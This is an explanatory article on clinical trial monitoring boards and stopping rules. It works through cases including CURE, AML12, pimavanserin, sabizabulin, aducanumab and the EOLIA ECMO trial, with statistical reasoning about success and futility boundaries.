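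The true figure was probably nearer 15. About half of the drug's benefit came within 30 days of starting treatment, and recruitment closed in September, so few patients were in their first 30 days during the last three months. Stopping would not have prevented all of these events, because 482 hospitals would have needed time to learn of the decision and switch their patients. But continuing also made patients outside the trial wait longer for the result.

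In AML12, waiting avoided a false result. If the trial had stopped in 1998, the investigators would have reported that a fifth course of chemotherapy roughly halved the death rate, and doctors would have had good reason to give it. Patients would have gone through another round of toxic treatment with no gain in survival. A later trial might have corrected the mistake, but investigators would have struggled to justify giving only four courses to half of the patients. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials describes a similar case with tifacogin, a drug for severe sepsis. The board continued the trial, and the analysis of 1,754 patients found that the drug had no effect on deaths. It also increased the risk of bleeding.

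These harms fall on different people. If a board continues a trial and the benefit is real, the harm falls on patients in the trial, who joined partly on the understanding that the board would protect them. If it stops and the benefit is false, the harm falls mostly on future patients. Continuing did not raise the chance of a false claim in either trial, so the decision depended on how the board weighed harm to one group against harm to the other.

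### Judging the boards by what they knew

Wheatley and Clayton called the AML12 board's decision "vindicated" by the later results, which the board could not have known in 1998. If the fifth course really had cut deaths by 45%, the board would have seen the same figures and could have made the same decision for the same reason. That decision might then have led to dozens of avoidable deaths in the four-course group, and people would have called it a disaster.

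Grant and colleagues list the outcomes that lead people to call a board's recommendation an error. One is stopping for a benefit that later disappears or becomes too small to convince doctors or regulators. Another is continuing in the hope of a benefit that never comes, despite a serious trend towards harm. Both judgments depend on what happened afterwards. Their review of research on small groups suggests judging a board by its process instead, including whether it reviewed the evidence thoroughly, heard from every member and settled disagreements by discussion.

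Stanev (2016), a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, goes further in *Quantitative Framework for Retrospective Assessment of Interim Decisions in Clinical Trials*, arguing that a decision is good if the board had a principled reason for it that it could explain in public, regardless of how the trial turned out.

To assess a decision, an analyst lists the actions the board could have taken, what might be true of the treatment, the consequences of each action in each case, and the stopping rules that were available. The analyst then chooses a way of scoring losses and calculates which action has the lowest expected loss. Stanev calls a decision permissible if it is best on at least one reasonable criterion.

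Which stopping rule performs better can depend on what counts as a loss. Stanev simulated a trial with ten patients per group and one look at the halfway point, and compared a rule resembling O'Brien-Fleming with a Bayesian rule, which picks whichever hypothesis the data make more probable. When each patient given the worse treatment counted as a loss, the Bayesian rule did better unless the treatment's effect was small. When only a wrong conclusion counted, the O'Brien-Fleming-like rule did better unless the effect was very large. Two board members can therefore agree about the data and still disagree about stopping if one is thinking mainly of the patients in the trial and the other of reaching the right conclusion.

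Stanev's most useful tool is to ask whether the board would have decided differently if one fact had been different. Suppose the second AML12 review had shown the same p-value but a believable 20% reduction in deaths, which would have required about 770 deaths instead of 110. The board's main objection would then have disappeared. Its reason for continuing was specific to the data it saw and would not have justified continuing indefinitely.

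A sceptical doctor might have been 95% sure before the trial that a fifth course would change the death rate by no more than about 30% in either direction. After the second review, that doctor's best estimate would have been a 25% reduction, with a plausible range of 3% to 42%. So even a fairly stubborn sceptic would have thought that the four-course patients were probably getting the worse treatment. The board's decision to continue was defensible, but it was harder than the word "vindicated" suggests.

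The same exercise suggests that the published reason for continuing CURE, the imbalance in bleeding, was incomplete. If the bleeding had been equal in the two groups, the board would probably have continued anyway, because only three months were left and the rule required a second crossing. If the bleeding had been as the board saw it but the trial had two more years to run, the harm to the placebo group from continuing would have been many times greater, and an imbalance of six bleeds would have been a weak reason to accept it. The short time remaining seems to have mattered at least as much as the bleeding, but it appears in Wittes's lecture and not in the trial report.

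Stanev also separates the choice of a rule from the decision made under it, and thinks that harm caused by an officially adopted rule is morally more serious than the same harm caused by careless monitoring. For CURE, this shifts some of the responsibility from the board to the planners, who had decided before the first patient joined that one crossing would not be enough to stop the trial.

The framework's weakness is that a decision can pass too easily. If it only has to come out best on one reasonable criterion, an analyst who knows what the board did can usually find a criterion that favours it. Stanev answers that the rule must also suit the trial and that boards should publish their reasons. Publishing reasons matters more, because reasons recorded at the time of the decision cannot be chosen later to fit the result.

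### How often boards continue past a boundary

Nobody knows how often boards overrule success boundaries. Stanev writes that exceptions to stopping rules are "not uncommon in practice" but gives no count, and the reviews that come closest counted other things.

The largest of these is *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues, 2008), which found 1,772 trials published in eight leading journals between 2000 and 2005. Of these, 586 reported a monitoring board or some form of interim analysis. Among those 586, 457 ran to their planned end or beyond and 53 stopped early for benefit. The 457 must include any trial that crossed a success boundary and still continued to the end, but the review did not separate such trials from the many that never came near one.

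Trial reports often omit the information needed for a count. Grant and colleagues examined 150 trials published in 2000 that reported a board or interim analyses, and found that 92 did not report the monitoring method. Montori and colleagues, in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (2005), found that 48 of 143 such trials did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision. When a trial crosses its boundary but continues to its planned end, its report can omit the crossing without anyone noticing, because there is no early stop to explain.

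Grant and colleagues cite a survey of a different kind of overruling, in which the people running a trial reject their board's advice. Of the 11 North American trial groups that replied, only one knew of a case where a board's recommendation to stop or change a trial had been rejected. In practice, boards seem freer to depart from a boundary than sponsors are to reject a board's advice.

The well-known cases are also a poor sample, because boards and investigators have more reason to write about avoiding a false benefit, as in AML12 and the CHARM heart-failure programme, than about being slow to accept a real one. A reader who knew only these cases would overestimate how often continuing turns out well.

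Better reporting has started with trial protocols. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what protocols should contain, recommends that investigators describe their stopping guidelines and state who will make the final decision to stop. Under its model wording, the trial may continue even if it crosses the success boundary. To count overrulings, researchers would also need the Z-value at each look and the board's recommendation. Some of that information already exists in the trial reports companies send to regulators. These may include the boards' minutes, usually in appendix 16.1.9, but the public rarely sees them.

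## Stopping once success is declared: pimavanserin and sabizabulin

The CURE board continued its trial after a striking interim result. In two later trials, of pimavanserin for psychosis in dementia and sabizabulin for severe COVID-19, the boards recommended stopping when the results crossed a success boundary. FDA then turned down both sponsors' requests to allow these uses. Following the boundary controlled the false-positive rate but left doctors and regulators with very little data.

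### Pimavanserin and the types of dementia

Pimavanserin treats hallucinations and delusions. The FDA approved it in 2016 for psychosis in Parkinson's disease, and its maker, Acadia Pharmaceuticals, hoped to extend its use to psychosis in any kind of dementia. In a trial called HARMONY, Acadia first gave the drug openly to 392 patients for 12 weeks. It then randomly assigned those who clearly improved to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo for up to 26 weeks, without telling them which they were taking.

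The main outcome in *Trial of Pimavanserin in Dementia-Related Psychosis* was the time to a relapse of psychosis. Any of four events counted as a relapse: a marked worsening of symptoms, a hospital stay for psychosis, use of another antipsychotic, or withdrawal from the trial or its treatment because the treatment was not working. The planners wanted 75 relapses and scheduled one interim analysis at about half that number, with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

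At the interim analysis, 28 of 99 patients on placebo had relapsed, compared with 12 of 95 on pimavanserin, for a hazard ratio of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.73). The one-sided p-value was 0.0023, below the stopping boundary of 0.0033, according to the briefing document that FDA (2022) prepared for its outside advisers. In September 2019, *Acadia Halts Dementia Psychosis Trial After Hitting Its Mark in Phase 3* (Bigica, 2019) reported that the board had recommended stopping for benefit and that Acadia had halted the trial.

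The pimavanserin result crossed the stopping boundary, although a slide in Wittes's lecture makes it look as if it had not. The slide compares a two-sided p-value of 0.005 with the one-sided limit of 0.0033, which is equivalent to a two-sided limit of 0.0066. The margin was small, with a Z-value of about 2.83 against the required 2.72. By a rough calculation, the trial would have continued if there had been two more relapses on pimavanserin.

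The boundary applied to all the patients together, but the results differed greatly between types of dementia.

| Type of dementia | Relapses on placebo | Relapses on pimavanserin | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 14 of 62 | 8 of 61 | 0.62 (0.26 to 1.49) |
| Parkinson's disease dementia | 10 of 20 | 1 of 15 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.18) |
| Vascular dementia | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1.07 (0.16 to 7.12) |
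| Dementia with Lewy bodies | 2 of 3 | 0 of 6 | not calculated |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | not calculated |
| All patients | 28 of 99 | 12 of 95 | 0.35 (0.17 to 0.73) |

The pimavanserin group had 16 fewer relapses than the placebo group, and the 35 people with Parkinson's disease dementia accounted for 9 of the 16. Without these patients, the hazard ratio rises to 0.60 and the one-sided p-value to 0.09. They also needed the trial least, because the existing approval for Parkinson's psychosis already covered them.

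Acadia argued that pimavanserin works in all the dementias and that the Parkinson's group only seemed to respond differently. Many people with Parkinson's take dopamine-like drugs for their movement symptoms, and these drugs can cause or worsen psychosis. Patients taking them might therefore relapse faster after stopping pimavanserin, and half of the Parkinson's placebo group relapsed, compared with fewer than a quarter of the Alzheimer's placebo group. FDA considered this explanation reasonable but impossible to test, because almost everyone taking the dopamine-like drugs was in the Parkinson's group. The Parkinson's estimate is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because it depends on a single relapse among the patients taking pimavanserin.

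Wittes believes that the board should not have followed its boundary. The case for continuing is that the drug's label would depend on the results for each type of dementia. FDA had told Acadia in 2017 that the label would reflect which patients the trial enrolled and how they responded, but the stopping rule did not account for this. A relapse was distressing but less serious than a death or a heart attack, so the placebo patients had less to lose from a longer trial than those in CURE.

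Even so, a longer trial might not have settled the question. If the Alzheimer's group had kept contributing the same share of relapses, it would have had about 41 by the planned end instead of 22. With 41 relapses, the chance of reaching conventional statistical significance is only about one in three if the true hazard ratio is 0.62, and about two in three if it is 0.47, the effect the planners had hoped for across all patients. Acadia needed a larger Alzheimer's group from the start, or a rule that prevented stopping until that group had enough relapses.

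The FDA rejected the application for dementia-related psychosis in April 2021. Acadia then applied for Alzheimer's psychosis alone, relying mainly on an earlier trial in 181 British nursing-home residents. After six weeks, pimavanserin had improved psychosis scores by 1.8 points more than placebo on a 24-point scale (p = 0.045), but the groups no longer differed clearly at nine or twelve weeks.

In June 2022, FDA's advisers voted 9 to 3 that the evidence did not show pimavanserin works in Alzheimer's psychosis. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) record that some members thought the question was still open because the trial had stopped early and included few Alzheimer's patients. Most of those who voted no wanted another randomised trial. FDA turned down the second application that August.

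### Sabizabulin and the boundary that moved

Sabizabulin began as a prostate cancer drug. Its maker, Veru, tested it in hospital patients with COVID-19 who needed oxygen or a ventilator, with two patients on the drug for every one on placebo. The main outcome was death from any cause within 60 days. Veru planned to enrol 300 patients, with one interim analysis and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

Veru changed this plan twice in early 2022. In January it moved the interim analysis from two-thirds of the patients to half, or 150, saying that this would reduce the effect of the early look on the final test. In March it cut the planned size from 300 patients to 210, citing falling COVID-19 cases and slow recruitment. The protocol amendment is dated 18 March, and Veru told FDA on 29 March, when 198 patients had already joined. FDA (2022) says in its briefing document on the drug that it cautioned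 against the cut and that Veru went ahead, explaining that it had not seen results comparing the two groups.

The interim analysis still took place at 150 patients, on 8 April, but those patients were now 71% of the planned total instead of 50%. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary becomes easier to cross as a trial nears its end, so the results from the same 150 patients had to meet a much less strict standard.

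| | Planned size 300 | Planned size 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the interim analysis | 150 | 150 |
| Share of the planned total | 50% | 71% |
| Two-sided p-value needed to stop | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Z-value needed to stop | 2.97 | 2.41 |
| Actual result (p = 0.0045, Z = 2.84) | boundary not crossed | boundary crossed |

By then, 19 of 98 patients on sabizabulin had died (19%), compared with 23 of 52 on placebo (44%). A Veru scientist told the advisory meeting that the board had voted unanimously to recommend stopping for clear evidence of benefit (FDA, 2022). If the trial had kept its original planned size, no stopping boundary would have been crossed at that point.

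Nothing in FDA's account suggests that Veru knew the interim results when it cut the trial's size. The protocol kept the company blinded and gave the comparison only to the board and an independent statistician. The slowdown in recruitment is also plausible, since the winter wave of COVID-19 had passed. If a sponsor changes a trial's size without knowing which treatment is ahead, and the statistician recalculates the boundary to match, the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

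The false-positive rate would rise if the sponsor did know the interim result. Suppose a sponsor kept the 300-patient plan unless the interim p-value fell between 0.003 and 0.016, in which case it cut the trial to 210 patients so that the result counted as a success. The false-positive rate would then be about 5.7%, a modest increase. But outsiders can't easily check what a sponsor knew, and a late change that turns out to decide the result invites suspicion even when the motive is innocent.

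A Haybittle-Peto boundary would have avoided the problem, because its interim threshold of p = 0.001 does not depend on the planned sample size. Neither sabizabulin nor pimavanserin would have crossed it. Another safeguard would be to agree in advance that a late cut in sample size cannot relax the next interim boundary. The unused type I error would then be available at the final analysis, so the sponsor would lose little.

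The trial would probably have succeeded without the cut. With 300 patients, it would have continued past the interim analysis. If the second half had then shown no difference, the Z-value would have fallen from 2.84 at halfway to 2.01 at the end, still just enough for significance. The main loss was the data from the 90 patients removed from the plan, assuming Veru could have enrolled them.

Stopping early made much less difference than the cut. Veru had already enrolled 204 of the planned 210 patients by the interim analysis, so stopping kept out only six. The 54 patients who had joined after the first 150 completed their follow-up. In the full group, 25 of 134 patients on sabizabulin died (19%), compared with 27 of 70 on placebo (39%).

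Subtracting the interim figures from the full results shows that, among those last 54 patients, six of 36 died on sabizabulin (17%) and four of 18 on placebo (22%). That is a gap of about 6 percentage points, compared with 25 at the interim analysis. With so few patients, the true gap among them could still have been as large as 25 points, or the drug could have done harm.

When an adviser asked about these patients, Veru replied that most had been less ill at the start, so one would expect fewer placebo deaths. That explains the death rate in the placebo group better than the rate in the sabizabulin group. Across the whole trial, 3 of 58 less-ill patients on sabizabulin died (5%), while the late joiners on the drug died at more than three times that rate.

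### Why FDA doubted a result that met its target

FDA accepted that the trial had met its goal and said that no single weakness invalidated the result, but it was concerned about the combination of several weaknesses in a small trial. Veru had expected 15% to 30% of placebo patients to die, and comparable trials had mostly reported 11% to 25% at 60 days, well below the 39% in this one. At one Bulgarian hospital, three of six placebo patients died and all seven on sabizabulin survived, although all 13 had started in the least ill category. If four fewer placebo patients had died before the interim analysis, the result would have missed even the relaxed boundary.

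Some staff may also have known who was getting the drug, because nurses opened the capsules and mixed the contents with water for patients with feeding tubes, and sabizabulin powder is yellow while the placebo was white. Although death is an objective outcome, knowing the treatment could affect decisions about ventilation or when to withdraw life support. Veru looked for signs of this and found none. The groups also differed in their earlier care: nine patients on sabizabulin, and none on placebo, had already received more than two weeks of standard COVID-19 drugs. These patients had survived that long, but they may also have been the ones who were not recovering.

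A success boundary does not protect against such problems, because its error limit holds only if the groups differ by nothing except treatment and chance. Enrolling more patients would have reduced the chance imbalances between the groups, but it would not have fixed the problem with the powder's colour.

The safety evidence was also limited, because only 149 people had taken sabizabulin for COVID-19. FDA's advisers voted 8 to 5 in November 2022 that the drug's known and potential benefits did not outweigh its risks. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Pulmonary-Allergy Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), some who voted yes shared the doubts but wanted to give patients facing a high risk of death another option while larger trials went ahead. FDA declined to authorise the drug in March 2023.

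### Why early stops exaggerate the benefit

The exaggeration that worried Pocock arises because trials that stop early tend to be those whose estimates are high by chance. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points, and five identical trials of it reach halfway with estimates of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 points. The estimates differ only by chance, and their average is the true 10 points. If the boundary is at 13 points, the trials with estimates of 14 and 18 stop, and their average estimate is 16.

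The other three trials continue. If the second half of each shows the true benefit of 10 points, their final estimates are 6, 8 and 10, which average 8. The average estimate from the stopped trials is therefore twice that from the completed ones, although all five tested the same drug in the same way.

Something like this happens in practice. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials of a treatment showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

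The gap was largest in trials that stopped with fewer than 500 events. HARMONY stopped after 40 relapses, and the sabizabulin board recommended stopping after 42 deaths. Bassler and colleagues also found that formal stopping rules did not noticeably reduce the gap.

Freidlin and Korn, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, had argued in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit* (2009) that stopping early has only a small effect on the estimate if the trial has a well-designed boundary and at least half of its planned information. Other statisticians objected to Bassler and colleagues' comparison of stopped trials with completed ones. In the five imaginary trials, the completed trials average 8 points, which is below the true benefit, because the trials with the luckiest results stopped early. Comparing the stopped trials with the completed ones therefore makes their overestimate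 look larger than it is.

The apparent size of the exaggeration depends partly on which trials are averaged. For example, a trial might have two looks, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary and a 90% chance of detecting the effect its planners hope for. If the drug works exactly as well as hoped, about 31% of such trials stop at halfway, and those overstate the effect by about 50% on average. The average overstatement across all the trials, stopped and completed, is only about 8%. If the drug works one and a half times as well as hoped, about three-quarters stop at halfway, and those overstate the effect by only about 13%. An early stop is therefore most misleading when the drug is only moderately good and the trial needed luck to cross the boundary.

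A large number of events helps because it lets a trial detect a smaller effect, and overstating a small effect by 50% is a smaller absolute error. A trial designed to detect a 20% reduction in the hazard needs about 850 events, and if it stops halfway it will report a reduction of about 28% on average. A trial designed to detect a 50% reduction needs only about 90 events and will report about 65% on average if it stops halfway.

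HARMONY was close to the second case. Its planners hoped for a hazard ratio of 0.47. If the true ratio were 0.47, the average observed ratio in trials that stopped at this interim analysis would be about 0.3, so the observed 0.35 is no sign that pimavanserin works better than the planners hoped. The true effect could easily be weaker than 0.47.

The exaggeration can disappear when a reader combines several trials of the same drug. Weighting the five imaginary trials by size, so that a stopped trial counts half as much as a completed one, gives an average of exactly 10 points, the true benefit. Leaving out the stopped trials would make the drug look worse than it is. But this correction requires other trials, and sabizabulin had only one earlier COVID-19 trial, with 39 patients. Some of FDA's advisers worried that authorising the drug would make its long-term benefits and risks harder to assess.

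## Futility rules followed to the letter: aducanumab and the EOLIA trial

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen halted two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim forecast showed that neither was likely to succeed. Seven months later Biogen announced that one of them had succeeded. In 2017 the monitoring board of EOLIA, a trial of an artificial lung, had recommended stopping for futility even though fewer patients were dying with the machine than without it. Both decisions followed rules that the trials' planners had set in advance. The aducanumab rule depended on an assumption that the interim results cast doubt on. The EOLIA rule worked as designed, but it could stop a trial for futility even when the treatment offered a benefit that many doctors would have wanted for their patients.

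### Conditional power in two trials at once

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. Patients with early-stage disease received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo by infusion every four weeks. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse. The planners hoped the drug would reduce the decline by 0.5 points, or about a quarter.

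The two aducanumab trials had one scheduled futility analysis, to be done once about half the patients had had time to complete all 78 weeks. Statisticians outside the sponsor would calculate the conditional power for each dose in each trial. If all four figures were below 20%, both trials would count as futile.

To calculate conditional power, let *t* be the share of the planned information collected so far and *B* the B-value, Z√*t*. Let *θ* be the Z-value that a full-sized trial would produce on average if the assumed effect were true. Then:

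conditional power = Φ[(*B* + *θ*(1 − *t*) − 1.96) / √(1 − *t*)]

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in square brackets. *B* is the contribution to the final Z from patients so far, and *θ*(1 − *t*) is the average contribution expected from the remaining patients. The last term, √(1 − *t*), is the standard deviation of the remaining patients' contribution, which varies by chance.

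The data determine *B* and *t*, but someone has to choose *θ*. Biogen's plan based it on the average effect in the two trials combined. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) gives the results for the high dose. Patients on the drug had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The conditional power was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. When FDA later asked for the same calculation using each trial's own effect, conditional power rose to 59% for EMERGE and stayed at 0% for ENGAGE.

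The table shows how the same data can produce both answers for EMERGE. Its Z-values are estimates, back-calculated from the published figures assuming both trials were exactly halfway through.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated Z-value at halfway | 1.5 | −1.25 |
| Contribution of the first half to the final Z | 1.06 | −0.88 |
| Needed from the second half to reach 1.96 | 0.90 | 2.84 |
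| Expected from the second half, on the trial's own trend | 1.06 | −0.88 |
| Conditional power, on the trial's own trend | 59% | 0% |
| Expected from the second half, on the pooled trend | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Conditional power, on the pooled trend | 13% | 0% |

EMERGE needed another 0.90 from its second half. If its own trend continued, the second half would add 1.06 on average, so the trial was slightly more likely than not to succeed. Under the pooled trend, which is the average of 1.06 and −0.88, the second half would add only 0.09. That gives EMERGE an estimated 13% chance of success, close to the 12% that the board saw.

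By the same calculation, EMERGE would have needed a halfway Z of about 1.7 to stay above the 20% line. A trial with that result is on course for a final Z of 2.4, well above the threshold for success.

Pooling was a reasonable choice when Biogen made it. Two trials give a more precise estimate than one, so chance is less likely to end a trial of a drug that works. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated this risk for trials with 90% power and a futility analysis halfway through. If the drug works as well as hoped, a single trial judged on its own trend falls below the 20% line 9.2% of the time. Pooling two such trials cuts the risk to 4.6% for each. But if the drug works in one trial and does nothing in the other, the risk for the trial in which it works rises to 17%.

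### The assumptions behind the forecast

The forecast assumed that aducanumab had about the same effect in both trials. FDA's neurology reviewers later argued that this assumption did not hold, and Gallo and Roychoudhury thought the people looking at the interim results would probably have noticed.

The evidence against the assumption was suggestive but not conclusive. If the drug had the same effect in both trials, estimates like those in the table would differ by this much about 5% of the time. The board could reasonably have suspected that the trials differed in some way nobody had yet identified. It could also have thought that chance had made the drug look better than it was in EMERGE and worse than it was in ENGAGE, in which case the pooled figure was the better guide to both trials.

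The calculation also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones, but Biogen had changed the dosing in 2017. About two-thirds of the patients carried a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling on the drug, so the planners had limited their high dose to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight. Biogen raised the limit to 10 mg after another study suggested that doctors could manage the swelling. If a higher dose works better, results from the patients who finished first would understate the effect in those still being treated.

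Biogen did not revise the futility rule to allow for the change. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, Emerson (2022) says he would have dropped the futility analysis at that point. Emerson, one of the statisticians who had criticised conditional power in 2005, also thought that a 20% threshold was far too high. He often recommends a futility boundary that corresponds to a conditional power of about 1.5% halfway through the trial, calculated from the current trend.

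Emerson also found the wording of the rule ambiguous. One version called for stopping if there was less than a 20% chance that both trials would succeed. Under another, neither trial was futile unless each had less than a 20% chance of success. With the pooled figures of 12% and 0%, both versions would stop the trials. With the separate figures of 59% and 0%, the first would stop both trials and the second would continue both, including ENGAGE, which had almost no chance of success.

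The board did not have to recommend stopping, because the boundary was non-binding and the analysis plan allowed the board to consider other data. Gallo and Roychoudhury argue that a board should treat crossing a futility threshold as a sign that stopping may be right, then look for reasons to doubt that conclusion. They would have considered continuing for a while to see whether the two trials kept diverging. A later analysis would also have included more patients treated after the dose increase.

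### A poor forecast and an unproven drug

The interim analysis used data up to 26 December 2018, and Biogen announced the halt on 21 March 2019. The trials continued during those three months, and patients and doctors still did not know who was receiving the drug. Biogen then analysed all the data collected up to the day before the announcement. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69, p = 0.012), a reduction of 22%. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined by 0.03 points more than those on placebo (p = 0.83).

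The FDA met Biogen that June and said it would have been "more appropriate if futility had not been declared". In October Biogen announced it would apply for approval. Its chief executive said the futility analysis had not properly accounted for the changes that let more patients receive the highest dose, according to the news site Alzforum.

The 12% figure now looks much too low as a forecast for EMERGE. Emerson estimated that the final data contained about 75% of the planned information. If EMERGE had continued and the drug had shown no effect in the remaining quarter, the trial would still have had about a two in three chance of success.

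None of this shows that aducanumab works. The forecast for ENGAGE was right, and ENGAGE was as large and well designed as EMERGE. Weighting the two final high-dose estimates by their precision gives an average benefit of 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.38 to a harm of 0.04. The interval includes zero and excludes the 0.5-point benefit the planners had hoped for.

Choosing the better of two trials also makes its p-value look stronger than it is. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of two trials reaches a p-value of 0.012 or lower is about 2.4%, twice the chance for a single trial. Emerson made a similar calculation and objected to treating EMERGE as if it had been the only trial.

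FDA staff disagreed about the evidence, according to minutes of internal meetings in March and April 2021 published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The neurology reviewers thought that ENGAGE did not undermine EMERGE, partly because fewer ENGAGE patients had received a long course of the highest dose. Patients in both trials who had received more than eight uninterrupted doses at 10 mg seemed to benefit by similar amounts.

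The Office of Biostatistics, which employs FDA's statisticians, concluded that the two trials did not provide substantial evidence of benefit. It had several objections to the explanation based on dose:

- Patients without the gene variant had been eligible for 10 mg from the start and generally received more of the drug, but they benefited less than carriers.
- Among patients who joined EMERGE after the dose increase, those on the low dose did better than those on the high dose.
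- The placebo group in EMERGE seemed to decline faster after the change, which could make the drug look better without any change in the patients taking it.

The clinical reviewer answered the last objection by comparing the drug with placebo before and after the change. The benefit was 0.35 points before and 0.38 after, so a worse placebo group in the later period did not explain the overall result. This does not resolve a weakness in the comparison based on eight uninterrupted doses. Patients who can take every dose may differ from those who cannot, so they are no longer a randomised group, and the reviewers had to match them with similar placebo patients afterwards.

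After the June 2019 meeting, FDA and Biogen set up a joint working group to analyse the data, and they later wrote a single briefing document for FDA's outside advisers. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen's BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) that this collaboration had compromised the agency's independence. The futility rule had been meant to settle the question without Biogen's involvement, but once everyone agreed that it was faulty, the company and its regulator had to decide together how to read results they had already seen.

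In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether EMERGE, considered with the other studies, could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab works. Ten said no, none said yes and one was uncertain, as NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee* reported.

FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021, as Aduhelm. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on its effect on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Here the measurement was amyloid in the brain, which aducanumab had clearly reduced in both trials. But in ENGAGE the high dose had reduced amyloid without slowing decline, so the measurement could not settle the dispute over whether patients benefited.

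The FDA required another trial to confirm the benefit. The European Medicines Agency recommended against approval, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomised trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial early. That trial might have resolved the conflict between EMERGE and ENGAGE, which had also been stopped early. Biogen said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

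### EOLIA and the triangular boundary

EOLIA tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and removes carbon dioxide. Doctors randomly assigned patients with severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, to early ECMO or to standard treatment on a ventilator. The planners expected 60% of the ventilator group to die within 60 days and hoped ECMO would reduce this to 40%.

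The EOLIA trial used a triangular design, with a look at the results after every 60 patients and a maximum of 331. The design can be drawn as a chart with the amount of information along the bottom and the accumulated difference in deaths up the side. Two straight lines start on either side of zero and slope upwards, the lower one more steeply, until they meet and form a triangle. The trial stops for benefit if its results cross the upper line. If they cross the lower line, it stops because an effect as large as the planners hoped for has become unlikely.

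This shape guarantees a decision by the time the lines meet, and it usually needs fewer patients than a trial of fixed size. It also puts the futility boundary well above zero late in the trial. By a rough reconstruction, the boundary at the fourth look of a trial like EOLIA would have been at a Z of somewhere between 1.7 and 2.0, so a treatment could be close to conventional statistical significance and still count as futile.

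The board recommended stopping the trial after the fourth interim analysis, at 240 patients. Combes, Hajage and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, reported the results for all 249 patients enrolled by then. In the ECMO group, 44 of 124 patients had died (35%), compared with 57 of 125 in the ventilator group (46%). The relative risk of death was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.04, p = 0.09).

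The rule for aducanumab would probably have let EOLIA continue. If the trend had held until 331 patients, EOLIA would have had a slightly under 50% chance of passing an ordinary final test at 1.96. If ECMO had worked as well as the planners hoped, the chance would have been about 75%. Both figures are far above the aducanumab rule's 20% threshold. The two rules give different results because conditional power is the chance that the trial will reach significance, while the lower line of the triangle is used to test whether the hoped-for effect is still credible.

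A reduction of 20 percentage points was a demanding target. The ventilator group did better than expected, so ECMO would have had to cut deaths from 46% to 26% to meet it. The observed difference of about 10 points, if real, would mean one life saved for every ten patients treated early. The planners had chosen a design that could stop the trial without settling whether an effect of that size existed.

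Patients who changed treatment made the result harder to interpret. Doctors could give ECMO to a patient in the ventilator group whose oxygen stayed dangerously low, because the patient might have died without it. They did so for 35 of the 125 patients (28%), and 20 of the 35 died. The main analysis still counted all 35 in the ventilator group, so EOLIA compared early ECMO with ventilation that had late ECMO as a backup.

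If late ECMO saved some of the 15 who survived, the trial understates how much better ECMO is than no ECMO at all. Three more deaths in the ventilator group would have brought a simple p-value just below 0.05. Combes and colleagues also reported an outcome that counted a switch to ECMO as a failure in the ventilator group. This outcome strongly favoured early ECMO (relative risk 0.62), but the doctors who decided which patients switched knew each patient's assigned treatment.

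In an editorial published alongside the trial, *Learning from a Trial Stopped by a Data and Safety Monitoring Board* (2018), Harrington and Drazen concluded from EOLIA that giving ECMO routinely to these patients was not superior to keeping it as a rescue treatment for those who got worse. This describes the comparison correctly, but "not shown to be superior" would be closer to the evidence, because the confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in deaths to a 4% increase.

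Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues reanalysed the trial later in 2018 using Bayesian methods, which combine the data with an explicit prior belief about the treatment. With a prior that added very little information, the probability that early ECMO reduces deaths was 96%. It was 88% with a strongly sceptical prior and 99% with an enthusiastic one. The probability that ECMO cuts deaths by at least a third, as the planners had hoped, ranged from 0% to 48% depending on the prior. So the board was right that the hoped-for effect had become doubtful, although some benefit was likely.

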